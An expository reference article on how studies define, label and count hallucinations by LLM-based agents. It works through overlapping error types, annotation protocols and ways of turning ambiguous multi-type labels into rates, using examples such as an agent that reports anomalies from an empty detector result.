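# Overlapping hallucination types and the measured hallucination rates of AI agents

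## What a hallucination rate for an agent measures

In AI research, a hallucination is output that seems plausible but has no basis in fact or in the system's input. The term became common for the errors of chatbots, which respond to a question with text. An AI agent is also built on a large language model, but it pursues a task over several steps, calling tools such as databases and forecasting programs, or operating software by clicking and typing. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, updates its memory and plans again. An error can enter at any of these stages, and later steps can build on it. The paper therefore defines agent hallucinations broadly, as fictitious or erroneous operations, and sorts them by the stage where they arise.

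A hallucination rate is the share of an agent's outputs that contain a hallucination. Researchers publish these rates to compare agents or to show that a new training method works. The rate depends on the agent, but also on how the researchers defined a hallucination, what they counted, and which tasks they ran.

### An example: the detector that returned nothing

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) includes a short record from Trajel, the paper's dataset of agents at work in a simulated industrial plant. A user asks whether the condenser water flow of Chiller 6, a cooling machine, showed any anomalies in the last week of April 2020. One agent downloads the sensor history and confirms that it includes the water-flow sensor. A time-series analysis agent runs an anomaly detector on that sensor's data and gets an empty result. A summarizing agent then tells the user that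 there were anomalies in the water flow that week.

Each unit of this work is a step, which usually has three parts: a thought (the agent's written reasoning), an action (often a call to a tool) and an observation (whatever comes back). The trajectory is the full ordered record of the steps, and the chiller trajectory has four. An annotator (a person) or a judge (an AI model) then decides whether anything in the record is a hallucination. Both use a taxonomy, a list of hallucination types with definitions, to label a single response, a step or a whole trajectory. An output is whichever of these a study labels.

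Hallucination types can overlap, so one output can carry several labels. Badave and colleagues label the chiller trajectory "procedural" because the agent claims to have completed a task without a valid tool result, and "factual" because it asserts an anomaly that no tool detected.

Turning labelled records into a percentage requires a definition of hallucination, a unit to count, and a rule for converting labels into a number. Even in the chiller run, the unit and the rule affect the result. The rate is one in one if the unit is the trajectory, but one in four if the unit is the step and only the summarizing step is at fault. A rule that adds up labels gives a count of two. Published studies differ most in how they define hallucination.

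### Four definitions

For Badave and colleagues, the test is whether something supports what the agent wrote or did. Let g be the thought or action in a step, E the observations from all earlier steps, K the specification of the task, and "role" the job that the system's designers gave to that particular agent. The step contains a hallucination when

g ⊭ E, or g ⊭ K, or g ⊭ role.

The symbol ⊭ means that g is not consistent with what is on the symbol's right. Either g contains an entity, value or claim that neither appears there nor follows from it, or g breaks a constraint. The chiller summary is not consistent with E, which contains a file name, a list of sensors and an empty string.

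The AI judge in the same study works from a prompt that is looser than the formula, so the formula is an imperfect guide to what the labels mean. The prompt describes a hallucination as something that isn't grounded in the input, something that contradicts verifiable system information, or reasoning that is inconsistent or fabricated. It describes a "scope" error as answering a different question or changing the target of the task, whereas the formal definition is that an agent acted outside its role. The prompt also has slots for the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response, but no separate slot for the tool results that make up E.

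Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, study agents that operate phones and computers by looking at the screen. They compare the agent's action with the best one it could have taken. Let s be the information available to the agent (the current screenshot, the instruction and the history so far), a the action it took, and b the best action given s. Then a is a hallucination when

π(a | s) > π(b | s) and Q(s, b) − Q(s, a) > δ.

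π is the probability the agent assigns to an action, Q is the expected eventual reward if the agent takes that action and then makes the best possible decisions, and δ is a tolerance for small differences. In plain words, the agent confidently prefers an action clearly worse than the best one available.

Jin and colleagues judge the agent against the best choice given s, because they want to leave out mistakes that are unavoidable with a partial view. A system that could see the page's underlying code, or knew what happened later, might choose better. Nobody can compute Q for the best possible policy, so human experts who see only s stand in for it. Annotators and judges label using a list of types and a "No Fatal Hallucination" option, which also covers slips too mild to affect the decision.

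*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler rule. It counts a trajectory as hallucinated if the final answer differs from the correct answer. The rule applies only to runs that end in a coherent and seemingly plausible answer, which excludes crashes and time-outs. Annotators then examine the intermediate steps to find the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer.

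The last definition comes from research on question answering without tools, but it also applies easily to an agent's final answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that a hallucination is confident incorrectness, where a response counts as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. They separate hallucinations from responses such as "I don't know", which leave the question unanswered but make the uncertainty clear to the reader.

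When a model gets a question wrong, Kim and colleagues ask it again with different phrasings and settings. If any version produces the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If none does and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a "confabulation". Both count as hallucinations. If no version produces the correct answer but the model expresses uncertainty in at least one, they do not count the error as a hallucination, even if the original answer was confidently wrong. The label therefore depends on the set of phrasings as well as the question. With instructions that asked only for an answer, 36% of the wrongly answered questions were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. With an added instruction inviting the model to admit uncertainty, the shares were 4%, 64% and 32%. Together, the two types of hallucination fell from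 98% of the wrongly answered questions to 68%.

A minority of published papers use this strict definition. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five major conferences and found that 35% define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

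The chiller run shows how the definitions differ. The printed record doesn't show whether the water flow was abnormal that week, and under some of the definitions that fact decides whether the run counts as a hallucination. Badave and colleagues published a verdict on this run under their own definition. The other entries below are inferences from the definitions, including those for an imagined run in which the agent admits that it has no result.

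| Definition | Agent reports an anomaly; the flow was abnormal | Agent reports an anomaly; the flow was normal | Agent reports that the detector returned nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Badave and colleagues: no support in evidence, task or role | Hallucination | Hallucination | No hallucination |
| Jin and colleagues: clearly worse than the best available action | Hallucination, if rerunning the detector was clearly better | Same | Only if a rerun was clearly better than stopping |
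| Liu and colleagues: wrong final answer | No hallucination | Hallucination | Probably outside the sample, for lack of a complete answer |
| Kim and colleagues: confidently incorrect | No hallucination | Hallucination | No hallucination |

Lucky guesses, where the agent's answer is right but it has no grounds for it, are difficult to classify. How often they happen varies widely with the material. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions of Chinese law, using a judge that searched each full trajectory for any of 27 types of error. On questions with a fixed correct answer, an average of 68% of the correctly answered runs still contained at least one error about the law, though the final-answer rule would count all of those runs as free of hallucinations.

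In Trajel, judging the process and judging the answer would give nearly the same results. The hallucination rate was 2.3% when the benchmark's own check recorded the task as complete and 90.0% when it did not. The comparison is loose because completing a task is not quite the same as giving the right answer. Still, it suggests that the choice of approach can matter a great deal in one domain and hardly at all in another.

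### The four agent studies and their samples

Four of these works measure agents, and each chose its tasks differently.

Jin and colleagues label single steps, in which the agent receives a screenshot, an instruction and a history, and produces some reasoning and one action. Their taxonomy has eight types, four for misperceiving the screen (such as seeing a button that does not exist) and four for faulty reasoning (such as ignoring the instruction). They first labelled a benchmark by hand to find out which AI models were reliable judges, then used those models to rate three small agents, each with about seven billion parameters. According to the most accurate judge, the agents hallucinated on 41% to 58% of the queries, and on 21% to 25% after extra training that Jin and colleagues designed to reduce hallucination. They describe the queries as "error-prone", so the percentages are a poor guide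 to how often the same agents hallucinate on ordinary tasks.

Trajel consists of 225 trajectories from six model configurations working on a set of 42 industrial questions. Badave and colleagues sort hallucinations into five types: factual, referential (mentioning something that never appeared), logical, procedural and scope. A human annotator and an AI judge labelled each trajectory independently. The annotators found hallucinations in 153 of 224 trajectories (68.3%), and the judge in 178 of 225 (79.1%). By the human labels, rates for individual configurations ranged from 52.4% to 81.0%. Badave and colleagues do not mention filtering for hard cases, and the counts fit a design with one run per model and question, except that one configuration covered only 15 questions. Trajel is therefore the easiest of the four samples to interpret, though its rate still describes only 42 questions about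 a simulated plant.

Liu and colleagues collected 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks, with questions on general knowledge, science, mathematics, everyday assistance and tool use. The average trajectory has 7.6 steps. Their taxonomy has five categories (planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use), divided into 14 sub-categories. Annotators marked 443 trajectories as hallucinated and 250 as not.

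The 64% describes the composition of a test set and can't be read as a hallucination rate, because of how Liu and colleagues selected the runs. They removed runs that ended without a complete answer and runs with only one or two valid steps. They also removed every run on which four AI judges fully agreed, because they wanted difficult cases for testing hallucination detectors. That last filter discards obvious successes as well as obvious failures, so it is hard to tell whether it raises or lowers the figure. They then deliberately balanced the categories.

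The legal benchmark is the largest, with 3,414 tasks across 17 areas of law. Its 27 hallucination types fall into seven groups and two layers. One layer has 19 types that concern the content of the law, such as citing a statute that does not exist, and the other has eight that concern the agent's procedure, such as misreading a tool's output. (An appendix gives nine procedural types, but the main table lists eight, which matches the total of 27.) The list effectively defines hallucination, since a run counts as hallucinated when the judge finds at least one of the types in it. The list is broad enough to include redundant tool calls, whereas the Trajel prompt instructs the judge not to flag an agent for choosing a suboptimal tool.

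On this measure, Zhou and colleagues report rates between 89.0% and 98.7% for 18 combinations of model and agent framework. Their filter clearly raises these rates, because they kept a closed-ended question only if six AI models, with four attempts each, failed every time. Closed-ended questions make up a little over half of the benchmark. They selected the open-ended tasks on other grounds, mostly the quality of the question or the presence of expert marking criteria.

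None of these figures measures how often agents hallucinate in everyday use, and comparing them does not show that legal agents hallucinate more than industrial ones. Comparisons within a single study are safer because the agents face the same tasks, but filtering out easy questions can still bias them. Zhou and colleagues used six models for this filtering, one of which belongs to the Qwen3 family. Three of the agents they then tested are also built on Qwen3 models, so those agents may have lost more of the questions they could have answered than their competitors did.

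## Why one error can belong to several types

An output can carry several labels because it contains several errors. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a corpus of Arabic questions and answers, labels spans of text, so that a wrong name and an invented source in the same response each get their own label. Marking spans does not help with a shared error, which is a single mistake that fits more than one definition. In the chiller summary, for example, a single sentence received two labels.

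Jin and colleagues give the most detailed discussion of errors that belong to several types. Their labelling protocol for screen-operating agents covers the boundaries between types case by case. Their eight types are listed below, starting with the four perception types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Case from the protocol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screen state | The agent misreads the condition of the whole screen | It starts work while the page is still loading |
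| Element existence | It refers to something that is not on the screen | It assumes there is a "Back" button in an empty corner |
| Element attribute | It misjudges how an element looks, what it does or how to operate it | It clicks a control that it should slide |
| Element relation | It misjudges how elements relate to each other or to the screen | It picks the wrong slot in a grid of days and times |
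| Instruction | It ignores the instruction for the current step | Told to click the back button on the screen, it goes back another way |
| Context | Its reasoning conflicts with the history or the permitted actions, or its action conflicts with its reasoning | It issues a command that is not on the list of permitted actions |
| Logic | Its chain of reasoning is broken | It goes back a screen to find meeting details, though nothing connects the two |
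| Fact | It lacks outside knowledge and makes something up | Asked for the weather in Paris, it picks Parinacota, a hamlet in Chile |

Jin and colleagues made this list by clustering observed failures and describing each cluster. Liu and colleagues built theirs in a similar way, from a pilot set of 140 trajectories. This method groups failures that look alike, but a new failure may resemble more than one group.

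### Types drawn on different dimensions

Some types overlap because they classify the same error by different criteria, such as whether a summary matches its source and whether it matches the facts. Older research on text generation dealt mostly with the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the standard definition as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided. Chatbots often answer questions without a source document, and later definitions also included factual errors. A widely cited 2023 survey by Huang and colleagues sorts hallucinations into factuality errors and faithfulness errors, and one sentence can easily be both. The agent's summary misrepresented the detector's empty result, so it was a faithfulness error whatever the chiller's water flow was that week. It was also a factuality error only if the flow was normal.

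Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to putting these two on one list. They define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or input, and factuality as correctness according to an outside authority. By these definitions, a model that repeats an outdated claim from its training data makes a factual error without hallucinating. A model can also hallucinate by departing from the user's document, even if its output is true. They object for the same reason to a second 2023 survey, by Zhang and colleagues, which separates conflicts with the input, the context and the facts. Neither survey has a category for output that is inconsistent with the training data.

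Their results show how far the two measures can diverge. They asked 13 models short questions drawn from Wikipedia, which they assume was in the training data of most advanced models. Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest hallucination rate, getting 27% of the questions it attempted wrong. But it declined to answer 57% of the questions and got only 32% of the full set right. GPT-4o got 45% of the questions it attempted wrong, but it got the most questions right overall, 53%, because it rarely declined.

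Bang and colleagues then divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which are inconsistent with the input, and extrinsic ones, which are inconsistent with the training data. Even these definitions overlap, because the researchers count a statement as intrinsic if the input contradicts it or merely fails to support it, and they describe extrinsic hallucinations as claims that the input can neither support nor refute. For example, a model summarizing a company's annual report might add a founding date that the report never mentions and that conflicts with the training data, which would make the error both intrinsic and extrinsic.

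Overlap between dimensions is not a problem if the labelling scheme allows for it. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of AI tools answering questions about documents, uses a scheme by Rawte and colleagues that rates every hallucination on three dimensions. Orientation is whether the model distorted a correct prompt or elaborated on an incorrect one. Category is the kind of error, such as a misstated number, and degree is how serious it is (mild, moderate or alarming). The same error can therefore be labelled both a misstated number and moderate. Severity should have its own scale because similar errors can differ in how much harm they do. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives the example of a system that summarizes medical consultations. Wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting could lead to inappropriate care, while wrongly reporting that the patient's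 wife was vomiting probably would not.

Zhou and colleagues apply the same principle to legal agents. They intend their two layers, legal content and agent procedure, to be independent, so a single step can contain an error in either layer, both or neither. They aim to trace each error to both a legal mistake and the mechanism behind it. For example, they list a response that alternates between calling a contract "not yet formed" and calling it "void" under doctrinal position confusion, a legal-content type. The response also meets their definition of self-contradiction, a procedural type that covers inconsistent legal characterizations within one output. A developer can use the two labels to identify both the area of law the agent confused and its failure to keep its reasoning consistent.

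In places, though, the layers are hard to keep apart. Zhou and colleagues include a rule for separating "element–fact mismatch", in the legal layer, from reasoning errors, in the procedural layer, which would be unnecessary if the layers were fully independent. Under this rule, a mismatch means attaching the facts to the wrong legal requirement, whereas a reasoning error breaks the chain of deduction.

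The examples make the choice between the two types look arbitrary. In the mismatch, the agent recites the requirements of a legal rule correctly but finds that someone acted in good faith although, according to the case description, that person knew the truth. In the reasoning error, a statute requires intent and the facts show only negligence, but the agent concludes that there was intent. In both examples, the agent has the rule right but wrongly concludes that the facts satisfy it. The judge in this study checks each of the seven groups of types with a separate prompt, so it could easily give both labels to a sentence like either of these.

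### One type inside another

Jin and colleagues describe their instruction type as a subset of their context type. Context errors are conflicts between the things the agent reads and writes, including its instruction, so an agent that ignores its instruction has technically made both errors. They keep instruction errors separate because such errors are so common, especially in models specialized for operating screens. These models often follow their own plan and ignore the instruction for the current step.

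To separate the reasoning types, the protocol sorts errors by where the conflict lies:

- between the instruction and the reasoning: instruction;
- between the reasoning and either the history or the permitted actions: context;
- between the reasoning and the action: context;
- within the reasoning: logic.

In effect, "context" now means any context error that is not an instruction error. Anyone comparing these figures with a study that has no separate instruction type would need to combine the context and instruction types, counting an output with both labels only once.

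Jin and colleagues present the list as a rough guide, and it has exceptions. If an instruction supplies the exact text to type and the agent types something else, the protocol classifies the mistake as a context error, although a reader would expect an instruction error. It does so on the grounds that copying text is a mechanical task that does little to test instruction following.

The exact wording of an instruction can also determine whether there is an error. Going back by another route violates the instruction "Click on the back button on the screen", but not "Go back to the previous screen", which specifies only the result. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem pedantic, but respond that an agent with only a partial view cannot assume that two different actions will have the same effect.

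Jin and colleagues point out that any mistake on a screen could count as ignorance of some fact about the interface, so the fact type could have covered every other type on the list. They prevent this by limiting the fact type to general knowledge from outside the interface, such as the difference between Paris and Parinacota.

### The same fact in two places

In another of Jin and colleagues' cases, an agent has to enter a PIN. The screen shows that it has already entered three digits, so it should next enter the fourth, 7. Instead, the agent concludes that it still needs to enter the third digit, 3. The protocol labels this a screen-state error because the agent could have seen on the screen how many digits it had entered, and a context error because its action history contained the same information. Typing into a text box without first clicking on it gets the same two labels for the same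 reason.

The agent's one mistake with the PIN has two labels because the agent could have avoided it by using either the screen or the history. Giving an agent more information can therefore increase the number of labels on its errors. The same wrong digit would be only a screen-state error without the history, and only a context error if the screen gave no sign of how many digits had been entered. Jin and colleagues take their histories from existing datasets, so the number of labels depends partly on what the datasets' makers chose to record.

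An error's type can also depend on what information the agent had. One agent needs to paste a web address that it copied earlier, but the summary of its history omits the address, so it makes one up from text on the screen. Jin and colleagues call this a fact error because the agent does not detect that the information is missing. They reserve the context type for agents that fail to use information they have. By that reasoning, the same wrong address would have been a context error if the history had included the right one.

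Similarly, in the chiller run, the detector's empty result showed both that the analysis had failed and that there was no evidence of an anomaly, so ignoring it met the definitions of two hallucination types.

### Types defined by hidden causes

Several of the eight types are defined partly by why the error happened. To label a wrong click, an annotator needs to know why the agent clicked there, and often can't tell from a screenshot and a pair of coordinates.

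In one case, the agent's reasoning names the "Layers" button on a map as its target, but the agent clicks an unrelated part of the map. It may have misread what the button looks like (attribute), recognized the button but misjudged its position (relation), or perceived everything correctly but acted against its own reasoning (context). Because the reasoning gives only the button's name, the protocol allows all three types.

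In a similar case, the agent also describes the button's shape correctly. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that it had identified the right icon, so they drop the attribute type, leaving relation or context. When an agent aims for a three-dot menu icon and clicks on empty space, they label the error as relation alone, presumably because that spot contains nothing the agent could have mistaken for the icon.

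The number of possible types therefore falls as the agent explains more. Two agents with the same fault could get different labels just because one describes its targets in more detail. The method also depends on the written reasoning accurately describing what led to the click.

The protocol sometimes relies on a theory of what happened inside the model. Jin and colleagues classify overlooking a button that is on the screen as an attribute error, although it seems to be an existence error. They think the agent registered the button but misread it, and so failed to recognize it as the target. They contrast this with agents that invent a button without regard to what is on the screen. The distinction is plausible, but an annotator sees only that the agent did not use the button.

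### Wholes and parts

In other cases, the error type depends on what annotators count as an object. For example, a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, asks an agent to select the pictures that contain cars, and the agent selects one without a car. If annotators treat the puzzle as a single screen element, the agent misread that element's content, which is an attribute error. If they treat the picture as a scene with objects in it, the agent saw a car that was not there, which is an existence error.

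Errors with sliders can also belong to two types. An agent that should increase the brightness taps the brightness icon instead of the track beside it. This is an attribute error if the slider counts as one control that the agent does not know how to operate, and a relation error if the icon and track count as two elements whose connection the agent has missed. Jin and colleagues consider both labels correct.

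### Rules that force a choice

Tie-breaking rules can reduce the number of errors assigned to more than one type. One of Jin and colleagues' rules, "Effect or Cause?", separates screen-state errors from attribute errors, which are hard to tell apart when a single element reveals the state of the whole screen. The annotator asks whether the element is the direct target of an interaction that would change the screen's state.

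A loading spinner shows that the page is loading, but tapping it does nothing, so it only reflects the screen's state. An agent that ignores it has made a screen-state error. A play/pause button also reflects the screen's state, since it shows whether something is playing, but pressing it changes that state, so misreading it is an attribute error.

The rule does not settle every case. Jin and colleagues still allow both labels for the play/pause button, because people may see the button and the state as inseparable, and they recommend recording "state or attribute" for the hardest cases. The rule also seems to conflict with one of their own labels. Under the protocol, an agent makes a screen-state error when it types into a text box that it has not clicked. But clicking the box is what would change the state, so under the rule this would be an attribute error.

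Rules of this kind work better when annotators can apply them to the text alone. Zhou and colleagues distinguish conceptual confusion from element misstatement by asking whether the model took the wrong conceptual branch. Their example involves apparent agency, a doctrine that protects people who reasonably believed that someone had authority to act for another. Treating such a case as unauthorized agency is conceptual confusion, whereas a response that correctly names apparent agency but claims that it requires fault misstates one of the doctrine's requirements. An annotator who knows the law can usually tell which error occurred without guessing at its cause.

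When a hallucination spreads into later steps of an agent's trajectory, Liu and colleagues classify it by its root cause in the earlier step. If an agent retrieves the wrong document and then reasons from it to a false conclusion, they would label the error as retrieval and not add a reasoning label. This prevents one error from getting extra labels for its consequences, but two categories can still fit the root cause.

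### The case for mutually exclusive types

Kim and colleagues' types are mutually exclusive, meaning that no error can belong to more than one. They achieve this by deriving the types from a single procedure, re-asking the question in different ways, rather than from a collection of observed failures.

Each new version of the question combines a paraphrase, an instruction about how to answer, and a setting for how randomly the model chooses words. None of them adds a hint. If any response is correct, the error is labeled a semantic illusion. If no response is correct but at least one, including the original, expresses uncertainty, the label is expressed uncertainty. Otherwise, the label is confabulation. Every wrongly answered question therefore gets exactly one label, so the shares of the three labels add up to 100%.

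Exclusive labels can also help in choosing a remedy. Kim and colleagues found that seven hallucination methods based on uncertainty estimates corrected, on average, about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations.

One could object that this result is circular, because confabulations are by definition the errors that rephrasing cannot fix, so methods based on prompting are bound to fail on them. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods saw only the original prompt, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't rephrase.

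Adding a paraphrase can reveal a correct answer but cannot remove one already seen, so an error can move from confabulation to semantic illusion but not back. The share of confabulations is therefore an upper bound on how often the model cannot reach the right answer. Kim and colleagues used up to 30 paraphrases and report that the rate of reassignment from confabulation to semantic illusion ranged from 18% to 24% and levelled off as the number of paraphrases grew. Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed well with those from all 30 (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The researchers recommend ten as a default.

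One correct response is enough to make an error a semantic illusion, and correct responses are often rare. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma 3 12B answered 17% of the variants correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 13% correctly. Some of these successes could be luck. A model with a 1% chance of guessing right on each attempt would succeed at least once in 30 independent attempts 26% of the time. It is somewhat reassuring that the number of semantic illusions levels off as attempts increase, since lucky guesses would keep adding more.

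The order of the two questions creates a stranger problem. If a model answers "I don't know" to the original prompt but answers one paraphrase correctly, these rules count this as a semantic illusion and therefore a hallucination, even if the model never stated anything false. Trying more paraphrases can thus turn expressed uncertainty into a hallucination. Kim and colleagues probably did not intend this, because elsewhere they define a hallucination as a confident error.

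The scheme also leaves out most of what the agent studies try to record. It does not distinguish a wrong date from an invented person, or a trivial error from a dangerous one. Kim and colleagues tested it on factual questions that models answered from memory, so the test could not include errors such as misreporting a document or skipping a procedure.

Applying the test to an agent would mean rerunning the whole task, perhaps with different tool results. If the anomaly detector worked on a second attempt at the chiller question and the agent then answered correctly, the original error would be classified as a semantic illusion. That label would omit the fact that the agent had reported findings from an empty result.

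Researchers seem to want more than one dimension for sorting hallucinations. Kim and colleagues also asked the 24 first authors in their survey which dimensions matter most, and let them choose as many as they liked. Nineteen chose whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies it, the distinction the rephrasing test is meant to capture. Eighteen chose whether the error comes from training or arises while the model generates its answer.

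### The case for overlapping types

Badave and colleagues describe their five types as "mutually clarifying" rather than disjoint. Each type is a separate yes-or-no decision, so a hallucinated step can have any of 31 combinations of types. They argue that the types are useful because they diagnose different faults: factual hallucinations point to problems with grounding in data, procedural ones to problems with the workflow, and scope errors to problems with coordination between agents.

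Labeling the error in the chiller run as both procedural and factual points developers to two possible fixes. They could add a check that stops the workflow when a tool returns nothing, and they could compare the final answer with the tool results. If they could use only one label, they might miss one of these fixes.

Annotators also need different evidence to identify each type. They can spot a factual hallucination with only the step and the true data. Referential and logical hallucinations also require the earlier observations, procedural ones require the task specification as well, and scope errors require knowledge of the agent's assigned role. An automatic detector that checks each step in isolation might therefore catch an error's factual side and miss its procedural side. If each error could have only one type, that detector's answer would be wrong whenever the official label was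 "procedural".

This approach lets annotators use several labels but doesn't tell them when to stop. Badave and colleagues formally define a referential hallucination as a mention of an entity, observation or earlier result that does not appear in the trajectory. The chiller's summarizing agent wrote that it would summarize the anomaly findings "based on the results", but there were no results. This seems to fit the definition, but the published labels for the error are only procedural and factual.

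The factual label formally requires data that contradict the claim, and an empty result does not contradict it. Under the formal definitions, procedural and referential would fit better than the published pair. The published pair does fit the AI judge's prompt, which classifies unsupported claims as factual hallucinations and limits the referential type to entities, systems or tools that do not exist.

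Kim and colleagues' types exclude each other because they are all based on one question, whether the model can produce the right answer at all. Badave and colleagues' types are based on several: whether a claim is true, whether the agent did the required work, and whether that work was its job to do. A study could reconcile the two positions by treating each question as a separate dimension and giving an error one label on each, much as Rawte and colleagues' scheme does. For agents, the difficulty is finding tests as clear as rephrasing a question. Jin and colleagues developed detailed rules for a single step on a single screen, but their annotators still could not always tell whether an agent had misread a button or missed it.

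## What several labels on one output can mean

When annotators cannot settle on a single type, Jin and colleagues let them record up to three. The correct answer for each output in their benchmark is therefore a set of types, such as {attribute, relation}. That set could describe one mistake or two, which affects a study's count of errors and how common each type is.

### "And" and "or"

Jin and colleagues recognize two relations between the labels in a set. In the "and" relation, each type of hallucination occurs in a different part of the output. In the "or" relation, a single hallucination at a specific point could belong to either type.

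In an "and" case, an agent's reasoning might mention a "Back" button that is not on the screen, and the agent might then issue a command outside its list of permitted actions. These are an existence error and a context error, and the agent could have made either without the other.

In the two "Layers" cases, an agent aims for a button on a map and clicks elsewhere. The labels on each error are alternatives, joined by "or". If the agent only names the button in its reasoning, the error could be one of attribute, relation or context. If it also describes the button's shape, the error could only be one of relation or context.

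Each agent made one bad click. The vaguer case has a third label because information about the cause is missing, whereas a third label in an "and" case would mean a third error.

Statisticians face the same ambiguity whenever their data consist of sets. Couso and Dubois (2014), in *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, call a set conjunctive if it describes something made up of all its members, and disjunctive if it lists possibilities, only one of which can be right. Dubois (2019), in *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories*, gives the example of the set {English, French}. The set is conjunctive if it lists all the languages someone speaks. It is disjunctive if it lists the person's possible nationalities at birth, and the birth certificate would show which one is right.

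Hallucination types do not always exclude each other in this way. The agent that clicked on the map might have both misread the button and misjudged its position. Jin and colleagues don't specify whether "or" allows for this. The calculations below assume that it does not, except where noted.

### The shared error

Jin and colleagues name only two relations, "and" and "or", but some of their own cases fit neither. This reference adds a third relation, the shared error.

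When an agent taps the brightness icon instead of the slider's track, "and" does not describe how the labels relate, because there is one tap and no second error elsewhere. "Or" does not fit either, because nothing about the case is in doubt, and Jin and colleagues accept both the attribute and relation labels. Whether a slider is one control or two elements depends on how people choose to describe the screen, so even a perfect record of the model's internal processing would not settle it. For the "Layers" button, such a record could in principle show what went wrong.

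The relation between two labels is "and" if one would still apply had the agent avoided the error behind the other. If that label would not still apply, the relation is "or" when better information about the agent would rule out one of the labels. Otherwise, the labels describe a shared error.

By this test, the agent that entered the wrong PIN digit made a shared error. It overlooked the same fact on the screen and in its history, and typing the right digit would have removed both labels. The agent arguably failed twice, first by misreading the screen and then by ignoring its history, but this is not an "and" case because the labels describe the output, which contains one wrong conclusion. Counting each missed opportunity would assign more errors to an agent simply because it had more chances to notice the right answer.

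At least six of the protocol's published cases carry or permit several labels, by a count made for this reference. The two "Layers" cases are "or" cases. The slider, the PIN and the text box that the agent failed to click are shared errors. The play/pause button could be either, because the protocol allows both labels but also allows "state or attribute". None of the six is a clear "and" case. Jin and colleagues chose these cases to explain difficult boundaries, so the mix in their full benchmark may be quite different.

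### One hundred outputs under each relation

Suppose a study labels 100 outputs using two hallucination types, A and B. Sixty outputs are clean, 20 have only label A, 10 have only label B, and 10 have both. The table shows what these counts imply if the two labels are related in the same way in all 10 double-labelled outputs. It assumes no output contains two errors of the same type. All figures were calculated for this reference.

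| Relation between the two labels | Errors | Outputs with type A | Outputs with type B | Outputs with any type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "And" | 50 | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Shared error | 40 | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| "Or" | 40 | 20% to 30% | 10% to 20% | 40% |

The any-type rate is 40% in every row because each double-labelled output contains a hallucination under every reading of the labels. Under the "and" reading, those 10 outputs contain 20 errors, which brings the total to 50 errors. If an error type can occur more than once in an output, that total and the two totals of 40 are minimums.

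A shared error counts fully toward both types, so the type rates are the same as under "and", although there are 10 fewer errors. Under "or", each of the 10 errors belongs to A or to B, but nobody knows which, so A could account for any number of them from none to all. The two ranges depend on each other, because every error that belongs to A is one fewer for B. If A's rate is 27%, B's must be 13%. If "or" also allows both types to apply, each range stays the same, but the two rates could add up to as much as 50%.

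The relation also affects what a developer can expect from a fix. Suppose a new training method eliminates every type A error and leaves all other errors unchanged. Under "and", the any-type rate falls from 40% to 20%, because the 10 double-labelled outputs still contain their B errors. With shared errors, it falls to 10%. For instance, the agent with the PIN would type the right digit if it read the screen properly, even if it still ignored its history. Under "or", the new rate is between 10% and 20%.

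A real dataset would probably mix the relations. If four of the double-labelled outputs were "and" cases, three were shared errors and three were "or" cases, there would be 44 errors, with A at 27% to 30% and B at 17% to 20%. Without knowing the relations, a reader can only tell that there are 40 to 50 errors, with A at 20% to 30% and B at 10% to 20%.

This uncertainty leaves the any-type rate unchanged only if every candidate label is a type of hallucination. Jin and colleagues tend to excuse an agent that slightly rewords a casual note, but they are stricter about search queries, where a small change can produce very different results. An annotator who could not decide whether to excuse a particular note would need the label "context or no hallucination". With such labels, the any-type rate would also become a range.

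### Ways to count "or" labels

The most cautious method is to report a lower and an upper bound for each type. Couso and Dubois explain that the lower bound is the share of cases in which that type is the only possible one, and the upper bound is the share in which it is one of the possible types. Dubois gives the example of an opinion poll in which people may give vague answers such as "left wing". A candidate's lower bound counts only the voters who name that candidate and no one else, and the upper bound adds everyone whose answer does not exclude the candidate.

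Bounds require only that the true type is among those listed, but they often don't show which of two agents has the higher rate. If one agent's rate for type A is between 20% and 30% and another's is between 25% and 35%, either rate could be the higher one.

To get a single figure, researchers have to divide each "or" error among its candidates. In the 100-output example, let w be the fraction of the 10 ambiguous errors that goes to A. Then

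rate of A = 20% + w × 10%

rate of B = 10% + (1 − w) × 10%.

With more types, the same idea gives

rate of t = Σ m(E) × w(t, E).

Here E is a set of candidate types, m(E) is the share of outputs with exactly that set, and w(t, E) is the fraction of those outputs assigned to type t. The fractions for each set add up to one. Couso and Dubois describe this as a strategy for sharing out weight, and the bounds are the lowest and highest results such strategies can produce. The table applies several of these strategies to the example.

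| Rule | A | B | What it assumes about the ambiguous errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounds | 20% to 30% | 10% to 20% | The true type is among the candidates |
| Equal fractions | 25% | 15% | A and B are equally likely |
| In proportion to the clear cases | 26.7% | 13.3% | The mix is the same as in the single-label outputs, two A for every B |
| Everything to the commoner type | 30% | 10% | All of them are A |
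| Annotators' probabilities, averaging 70% for A | 27% | 13% | The annotators' probabilities are accurate |

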